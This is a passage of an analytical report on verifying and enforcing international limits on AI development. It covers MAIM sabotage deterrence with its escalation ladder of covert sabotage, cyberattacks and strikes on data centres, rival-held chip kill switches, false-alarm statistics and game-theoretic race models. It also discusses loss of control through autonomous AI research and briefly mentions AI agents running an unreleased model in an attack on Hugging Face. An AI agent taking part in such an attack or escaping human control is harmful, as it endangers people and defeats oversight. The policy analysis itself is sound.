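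Total transparency, like the publication of any algorithm, relies on covert projects having too few chips to make much use of what is published. It therefore depends on the hardware controls it is meant to supplement. If algorithms improved so much that a small cluster was enough, publishing them would be dangerous even if every large data centre were perfectly supervised.

Publication would also remove much of the reward for discovery. The AI Futures Project is counting on this to slow algorithmic progress, but the smaller reward might also discourage useful work, such as making models cheaper to run. Planned Obsolescence expects safety research to benefit, because scientists could discuss problems openly from the start. But it calls the plan very difficult, because the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and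 give up much of the American lead over China. Its author, who is working on a more limited system of outside auditing, thinks such a system is the most likely outcome.

Another difficulty, according to an essay on the website Algorism, is that people still have to judge the evidence. They must decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or a covert project, and whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways Plan A could fail includes regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed. The essay acknowledges that the plan gives governments strong incentives not to cheat, since each could destroy the other's newest computers, but argues that incentives cannot stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves.

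Algorism's remedy is a code of conduct for the people in charge, with commitments to truthfulness and responsibility. This seems weak, because a leader willing to explain away an alarm can do the same with these commitments. A better safeguard is to let thousands of researchers read the warnings, so that a regulator who ignores one will have to defend that decision to them. If the warning is in a confidential report, the regulator may never have to defend ignoring it.

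Governments can still disagree about research that both can see. In the scenario, Chinese regulators think some research on continual learning is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping settle the matter by bargaining and threatening each other. A critic on LessWrong objected that two governments would be reluctant to sign an agreement with no procedure for resolving such disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even this arrangement was much better than the present one. Openness would at least mean that both governments were arguing about the same research, whereas today each would first have to find out that it existed.

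## What rivals do when they detect cheating

Mutual monitoring does little to make governments safer unless they can also stop a cheater. It stabilizes a balance of power when a would-be cheater expects a painful response before its project succeeds. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, any plan to impose limits by force assumes that rivals can stop a cheater early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

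Suppose rivals have a 90% chance of detecting a secret project, a 50% chance of deciding to act on the evidence, and an 80% chance of acting effectively and in time. Their chance of stopping the project is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%. Better monitoring that raised the chance of detection to 99% would increase this only to about 40%. If the rivals instead became 90% likely to decide to act, it would rise to about 65%.

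The size of the penalty matters too. If *s* is the chance that rivals stop the project, *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and *L* is what it loses if they stop it, cheating pays when

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *L*.

If a breakout has a 36% chance of failing, the loss from failure must be about 1.8 times the gain from success to deter the cheater. At a 65% chance, a loss of just over half the gain is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but a successful breakout might bring dominance over every other state, and it is hard to think of a penalty 1.8 times as large.

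### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

Under MAIM, rivals respond to cheating with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed the scheme, present it partly as a description of the existing situation, since they think powerful states can already disrupt one another's largest AI projects and would do so to avoid being dominated. They also recommend ways to make the arrangement safer.

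Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. They think the most likely way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. A recursion could also produce an AI that nobody controls, so even the leader's allies would have reason to stop it.

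They think rivals have the means to do so. A leading project needs chips worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

The responses form an escalation ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** The rival's training runs quietly go wrong.
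3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable data centres or the systems that support them.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles destroy the data centres or their power plants. This is the last resort.

Each step is meant to show growing alarm while leaving the rival a chance to stop. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system that is easier to verify.

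Proposals to make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more stable include having states explain their escalation ladders in advance, discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, and tie their threats to specific security interests. They also include inspections and checks on where chips are. The original MAIM plan would put data centres in remote areas so that an attack would kill few civilians.

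Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would avoid protecting their AI projects too well, because a project that nobody could sabotage would look like a bid for dominance. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, a post on LessWrong, calls MAIM unrealistic and recommends making AI systems harder to disable instead.

### Whether rivals can see enough to act

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will often misjudge their rivals' progress. States that count chips can miss better algorithms, and senior American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. AI might also advance in sudden spurts, and at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, many more than a foreign intelligence service can easily follow. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent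 who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its discoveries.

In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials respond with sabotage because they think China is racing ahead. In another, they miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. The fear of missing a real breakthrough makes needless attacks more likely. Each government may also expect to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first.

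Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their proposals for transparency would help. This is a fair reply, but it leaves out how the threat of sabotage itself affects visibility. Arnold points out that a state that expects sabotage has more reason to hide its work and spread false information about it. Threatening sabotage without inspections could therefore make rivals harder to observe.

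### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and concludes that AI lacks four and may lack the other three. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming, tell who launched it, and be nearly certain of striking back. Sabotage of an AI project is much less certain to succeed. The owner could rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere, and might spread future projects over many sites or protect them underground.

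Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this comparison is irrelevant because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike if it intends to act first, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival that would never learn who was responsible. That answers several of the seven points, but sabotage still has to stop the project. For that, they rely on AI companies' current vulnerability. Protecting a project against every kind of attack would take a long time and slow its research.

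This advantage could disappear as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Without sabotage as an intermediate option, a government would have to choose between spying on a rival and bombing it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their essay. A state that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. *L* in the formula above is then close to zero, so the state does better to keep going however small the chance of success.

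Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on defence that it would rather spend on research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would also know what it intended. These effects would slow the state, but they don't obviously give it a reason to stop. To have that reason, it must stand to lose something it could have kept by complying, such as trade or the right to run legal data centres.

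### Red lines and escalation

AI usually improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could say which step justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Anthropic's position in November 2026 shows why this line is hard to apply. AI at Anthropic still needed human help with the most important stages of training, as METR found, so the company was below the line. But the company could take many more small steps before anyone agreed that it had crossed.

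David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, worries that once a recursion begins, it could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that states with good verification could set an earlier line with a larger safety margin.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a vague line can deter rivals. American generals have indicated that they would answer a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons if it were destructive enough, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague, and want governments to keep talking about which developments would provoke them.

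The cyberattack example is weaker than it looks. Nobody blacks out a country gradually or by accident, but a company could automate its research gradually, without any government deciding to cross a line.

Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy as an argument against MAIM. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If vague nuclear threats protect the American power grid, they may protect American data centres too, so China might see sabotage as riskier than letting the US pull ahead. MAIM works only if the US fears Chinese sabotage more than China fears American retaliation.

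Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once security officials understand the danger, governments will treat a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. That may happen, but attitudes would have to change in both China and the United States at about the same time. If Chinese leaders came to see an attack on a data centre as self-defence while American leaders still saw it as an act of war, the change would make war more likely.

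### Plan A and reversible progress

Under Plan A, rivals would agree in advance on how to disable each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a version of MAIM. The main difference from MAIM is that both governments would build the means of destruction into the new data centres.

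Both countries would need a way to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed, because Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if developers were a year from superintelligence when the deal began in 2029, by 2033 they might have enough computing power to get there in about a month. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries to something like their original positions.

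Kokotajlo suggests two methods and would use both:

- **Switches held by the rival.** American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If the codes stopped, so would the chips.
- **Data centres abroad.** The United States might build in Mongolia, where China could seize the sites, and China might build in Canada, within reach of the United States. Staff would probably destroy their own chips before the enemy arrived.

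Either method should be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the host countries as strategically convenient, though they have their own interests. Kokotajlo says other countries could host the data centres instead, and that a host might gain influence over AI, access to information about the data centres, and perhaps part ownership of them. But a host that owned part of the data centres would also want a say in whether anyone could destroy them.

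Destruction is meant to be very expensive for the government that orders it, so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute. Governments would use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, to settle smaller disagreements, like whether to ban a new training method.

### Whether anyone would press the button

Tom Davidson examines this arrangement in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026), comparing the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up beside a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast.

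| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Time for an acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

Rivals would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within that time. The cheater might already have disabled the switches, sent troops to defend its sites, or copied its best models elsewhere. Stopping a cheater would be harder with more countries involved. If some European data centres were within reach of the US and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own.

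Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation stops the attacker in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it could stop the government that is supposed to punish a cheater. If the US cheated, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. Both countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centres, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

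China could also end up further behind the US. In the scenario for 2040, the US has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each also stores chips that the other cannot destroy, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only those chips survived, the US would have 80% of the total and China 8%, so China would fall from more than half of US computing power to a tenth.

In his 80,000 Hours interview in late July, Kokotajlo agreed with Davidson that the costs would be huge. He thinks they should be, because governments would then act only to prevent something worse. If governments weren't frightened enough to destroy the chips, the danger would probably be lower, and the world would still have gained several years of slower progress. He admits that governments might misjudge the danger, and says bad decisions by regulators are his greatest concern.

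His reply makes sense for a government that understands the danger and has time to think. It works less well for one that spends a few days deliberating when an acceleration is nearly over, or for one that is terrified but expects pressing the button to leave it even weaker.

Forethought offers two solutions. Governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when the systems detect a violation. Or governments could stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly, so that computing power doesn't accumulate. But better algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and they may produce AI whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with algorithms, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

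### Putting the chips under an international body

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does, so there is no single global regulator. A more centralised system would put the most powerful chips in a few secure sites run by an international body, which could cut off any country that broke the rules.

If an international body provided the most powerful AI to its members, punishing a cheater would be easier. The body could cut off the cheater while still serving everyone else, so the other members would have less reason to let the violation pass. But they would still have to agree that a violation had occurred. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to block action over Syria's chemical weapons, and the US or China could do the same in a body that needed the consent of both. If the body could act without their consent, whoever controlled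 it would control the world's most powerful AI, which would be close to having a single controller.

| | MAIM | Plan A | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any state with the means | The rival that holds the switches or can seize the sites | The body's members or managers |
| What the cheater loses | Its project | Its new data centres, and perhaps its factories | Access to shared chips |
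| What the punisher risks | Retaliation, possibly war | Its own new data centres and factories | Little, if the cheater has no chips of its own |
| Main weakness | Sabotage may fail or escalate | The punisher may back down | Members may block action, or someone may capture the body |

Governments could combine the last two. The body would run the chips, and each major power would keep a switch to turn them off. No power could then use the body to dominate the others, but any of them could threaten to shut it down in an unrelated dispute.

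### Why most alarms could be false

Governments also have to decide whether to believe an alarm. Suppose a rival has a secret project in 2% of years. The monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of those years and in 5% of years without a secret project.

Suppose that over 1,000 years, a rival has a secret project in 20, and the detection system catches 18 of them. It also raises false alarms in 49 of the 980 honest years. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones, even though the system is fairly accurate, because honest years are so much more common.

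If deterrence works well, an even smaller share of alarms will be correct. Suppose fear of punishment makes secret projects so rare that they occur in only 0.5% of years. Only about 8% of the same system's alarms would then be correct.

A second method of detection helps a great deal if it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first method's.

| Evidence | Chance that there is a secret project |
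|---|---|
| None yet | 2% |
| One alarm | 27% |
| One alarm, but a second method finds nothing | 4% |
| Alarms from two methods | 87% |
| Alarms from three methods | 99% |

A government that attacked after any single alarm would detect 90% of secret projects, but it would have a 40% chance of attacking an honest rival at some point in ten years. Waiting for two independent alarms would reduce that chance to about 2.5% and the detection rate to 81%. Waiting for three would reduce the detection rate to 73%.

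Real detection methods often give false alarms for the same reason. The cloud-computing service in Arnold's example would show up in both chip sales records and electricity use. If half of one method's false alarms had a cause that also set off the other, an alarm from both would be right only about 39% of the time. This is another reason to combine different kinds of evidence.

False alarms are a serious problem for Davidson's idea of automatic bombing. An AI system that made a new judgement each day would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7,000 per day to keep the yearly rate at 5%. Even then, most of its alarms would be false if secret projects were as rare as in this example. The system would have to be far more reliable or wait for several independent signals, and waiting could defeat the purpose of automating the decision.

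### Matching the response to the evidence

Suppose that a needless attack does harm *C* and a justified attack prevents harm *B*. Attacking is better than doing nothing if the chance of a secret project is greater than

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If a missed breakout and a needless attack would be equally harmful, a government should be more than 50% sure that a rival is breaking out before it attacks. But if it thinks a missed breakout would be ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%. A single alarm that is probably false would then be enough to justify an attack.

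Before attacking, the government can ask for an explanation or demand an inspection. A check as accurate as the first alarm would raise the probability of cheating from 27% to 87% if it also indicated cheating, and lower it to 4% if it did not. Checking first is nearly always better than attacking at once if the answer will arrive while the government can still stop a breakout. A government with less time is more tempted to act on the first alarm, so limits that slow a breakout also make mistaken attacks less likely.

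The response to a single alarm should be quick and easy to undo, such as an inspection at short notice. Two independent alarms might justify sanctions or a halt to chip deliveries. Destruction makes sense only when several kinds of evidence agree and milder steps have failed.

Switches held by a rival could be useful well before that point. If the chips restarted when the codes resumed, a government could shut down a suspicious data centre for a week while inspectors looked inside. Its rival would probably do the same in return, but both would lose only a week of computing, so the threat would be more believable than a threat to destroy everything. A mistaken shutdown would be expensive but, unlike a missile strike, reversible.

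Hidden chips would have no such switches, so a shutdown couldn't directly stop a covert project. But the government behind it would lose the use of its declared data centres until it let inspectors in, so cheating would put more than the covert project at risk.

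## Whether knowing a rival's progress slows the race or speeds it up

Monitoring can restrain a government through the threat of punishment, but also through reassurance, since a government that sees its rival holding back may be content to do the same. It might instead learn that the two are almost level and that it could win with a reckless sprint. Economists and other researchers have built several models of AI races, which give different results on whether knowing a rival's progress slows the race or speeds it up.

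### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The two games can differ in only one payoff, as in this made-up example.

| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | Value to the state in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to the state in a trust dilemma |
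|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Race | Hold back | 12 | 8 |
| Race | Race | 4 | 4 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that sees its rival holding back raises its payoff by 2 if it races, so monitoring helps only if the rival can also punish cheating, for example by sabotage or by starting to race itself. In the trust dilemma, racing would lower the state's payoff by 2, so seeing that its rival is holding back can be enough to keep it from racing.

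If a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above two-thirds, so the state doesn't have to be certain, but monitoring has to keep its confidence above that level.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence, because a chief executive who meant to cheat would have good reason to say the same thing.

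### Whether a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing far too dangerous.

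As under MAIM, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A rival might wait if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Losing control of such a powerful system would be catastrophic, and it would also be more likely, because the AI would have to improve extremely fast to surpass every other army and AI. Even if a state avoided war and kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overthrow their own government.

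A state that understood these dangers would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to. The worse a race would be, the less confident the state needs to be that its rival will hold back. If racing alone were worth 2 in the table and racing together 1, a state would hold back if it saw more than an 11% chance that its rival would too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification, and that states might not need to threaten force to sustain it.

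However, another of their examples implies that monitoring would have to be very good. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. The United States will then build one unless monitoring makes it more than 90% sure that China is holding back. A state that feared coming second less than losing control would need less confidence.

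### RAND's race model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows when each game arises. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from disasters such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

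A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that lets its rival accelerate alone has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating too raises that chance to 50%, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries will accelerate if the harm from the disaster is 10, but both can be content to hold back if it is 25.

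Katzke and Futerman's argument has a serious problem, because a decisive military advantage makes winning more valuable as well as more dangerous, and the added value could outweigh the added danger. They avoid the problem by assuming that states want to survive and have little interest in dominating others. A government that did want to dominate, or that trusted its own engineers to keep control, might see the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

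Under the RAND payoffs, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival is holding back exceeds the gain divided by *c*, the loss from disaster. With a gain of 16, the threshold is 64% if *c* is 25 and 10% if *c* is 160. If *c* is less than 16, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival is.

Repeated play can make restraint possible even then. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each starts with the baseline strategy, and if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and that accelerating makes no difference to what a country earns in the meantime. A cheater that has *k* rounds before its rival responds expects to gain

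(1 − 0.9ᵏ) × 16.

If the disaster is a loss of 10, cheating isn't worthwhile as long as the rival responds within nine rounds, although the same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the rival must respond after a single round to deter cheating. In this model, as in a breakout, faster progress leaves less time for monitoring to work.

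Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint is easier to sustain when careful development brings more benefit along the way than hasty development. Their result depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last. If the countries knew, each would accelerate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Expecting this, each would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

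### Knowing who is ahead

Besides watching each other's choices, rivals might learn how capable the other is. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) finds that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. The teams may know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

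A two-team version shows why knowledge can be harmful. Each team has a capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the higher value of capability minus safety level, and its AI is safe with probability equal to its safety level. Each team values only its own safe victory and regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose both teams know their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The leader can choose a safety level of about 0.2 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. If it chose a higher level, the rival could win while taking some precautions of its own. The leader therefore settles on 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The average gap between two such teams is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%.

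If the teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A weak team doesn't know that it needs to gamble, and a team that is barely ahead doesn't know how easily it could lose. If each team knows only its own capability, the average chance of disaster is again about 67%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they are far apart, but may lead them to cut corners to win if they are close. In a small version of their model, a known lead of 0.7 lowers the chance of disaster to 30%, while a known lead of 0.1 raises it to 90%. Revealing capabilities makes this race safer only if the lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

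The result also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones in most cases. In the small version, which is an extreme case, the slightest lead guarantees victory. If a small lead improved a team's chances only a little, the team would gain less by giving up safety to get ahead.

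This is an argument against publishing exact comparisons of the leading American companies. It is weaker for comparisons of the United States and China, where the gap is wider. But a known lead may not stay reassuring for long. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that starts behind can catch up or overtake the other.

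### When firms can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so none of them can slow down because a rival has. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. The paper, published shortly after Amodei called for pacing, examines when profit-seeking firms would pace without being forced to.

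Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the leading firm's capability passes it, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, may increase as capability gets further above the threshold.

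Until a disaster strikes, firm *i* earns

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ),

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together.

The simplest case has the same hazard, *λ*, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β*, and they face the hazard. If both pace, developing at speed *g*, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but they are safe. When firms discount future profits at rate *r*, the two options are worth

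- **Pacing:** 1 ÷ [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]
- **Racing:** 1 ÷ [*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*]

for each unit of current profit. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing to joint racing if the hazard is at least 5% a year.

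This is a joint preference, but each firm controls only its own speed. A firm that slows from racing to pacing loses 15 percentage points of yearly profit growth, or (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains 10 points, or (1 − *g*)*β*, leaving a net loss of 5 points.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own plan. In their main result, each firm's plan depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. With these numbers, there are three regions.

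| Hazard above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Either firm would gain by racing, even if its rival raced too |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm whose rival always races should race as well |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not constant racing | A leader would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did |

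In this model, once the hazard reaches 5%, both firms prefer pacing together to racing, and pacing becomes an equilibrium. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes 15%. Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in a trust dilemma and could get stuck in a race that neither wants. They can avoid it if each expects the other to pace, but to start racing if it sees any cheating.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by matching it. If *g* were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%.

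Pacing is harder to begin if capability is already far above the threshold, because existing models remain dangerous during a pause. The firms would give up growth and still face the hazard until safety caught up. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15% a year, two evenly matched firms would do better to keep racing if safety needed more than about three and a quarter years to catch up. Monitoring would let each firm confirm that the other had paused, but a pause that long still wouldn't be worthwhile.

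### When new capabilities stay hidden

Firms can often hide a new AI model until they release it. In another version of the theoretical model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only after a fixed deployment lag, *L*. A firm can therefore race in secret for that long before its rival sees anything. By then it leads by *L*(1 − *g*), and it never loses that lead because its rival can't go faster than full speed.

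Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities matters only when the hazard is intermediate. When the hazard is low, pacing fails even with a very short lag. When it is high, pacing can survive any lag, because secret racing isn't worth the danger even if the rival never responds. In between, pacing is possible only if the lag is below a limit. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15%, their formula gives these limits.

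| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | About 3 years |
| 10% | About 5 years 9 months |

At a hazard of 6%, a firm that raced secretly for a year would gain a lead that kept its profits about 10% higher than if the firms were level, just enough to offset the danger of the race that followed.

These limits seem generous because the example describes a slow industry. If profits, hazards and discounting all changed ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long, and one year would become about five weeks. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's acceleration from METR about thirteen months after it began. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could make pacing easier by revealing internal progress before deployment. Evaluators would help most if they reported regularly, since a single study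 may arrive too late.

The assumption that a hidden model creates no danger is questionable, because most of the OpenAI agents in the attack on Hugging Face were running an unreleased model. If hidden models are dangerous, a firm has less reason to cheat, since it would face some of the risk before it earned any extra profit. If it cheats anyway, its rival may be in danger without knowing it.

### Knowing that a rival has stopped

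A firm may also want to know whether its rival has stopped, and how quickly it will find out. Fudenberg and Koh study this in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026). In that paper, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further. Once both firms stop, they face no more risk and keep earning profits from what they have built.

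If firms see each other stop immediately, they won't race beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. If the news travels slowly, however, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In one of the paper's examples, where the hazard and the effects on profit stay constant, racing forever can be an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

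(*λ* − *α* + *β*) ÷ (*rα*).

Fudenberg and Koh use *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, which gives a delay of 15 years if the rates are yearly. Firms tolerate such a long delay because racing is extremely dangerous in this example. With a hazard of 1 a year, a disaster would arrive after one year of racing on average.

Faster news about a rival can do harm when each firm also thinks the other might be irrational and never stop. If the firms agreed to stop on the same date, each would be tempted to continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. Faster news would strengthen this temptation by shortening the wait for proof. Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope that the other followed. Faster news would make this safer, because a rational rival would respond sooner.

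In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. An agreement to stop together can work if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, and stopping first makes sense if it takes less than about 7 months. Between these limits, neither works, and the firms race until disaster strikes. The gap disappears if they see more than about a 12% chance that the rival is rational, though a less dangerous technology would change these figures. Governments that improve monitoring gradually could therefore make things worse for a time if trust starts very low. Some trust is always necessary in this example, because even instant news isn't enough when the chance of a rational rival is below about 5%.

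### How people behave in an experimental race

People may not calculate as perfectly as the firms in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

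Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 players, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

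These findings suggest that monitoring could either slow a race or speed it up. Players who saw a cautious opponent tended to be more cautious themselves, whereas seeing that they were losing may have made them reckless. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger overall, because it had no comparison group of players who couldn't see their opponents. Since Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions failed, other researchers would need to test them again.

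### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what rivals can see and whether they can respond.

| Model | How rivals choose | What they can learn | Effect of knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Once | Capabilities, before they choose | More danger on average |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated version | In rounds, until AGI arrives | Whether the rival accelerated earlier | Punishment becomes possible |
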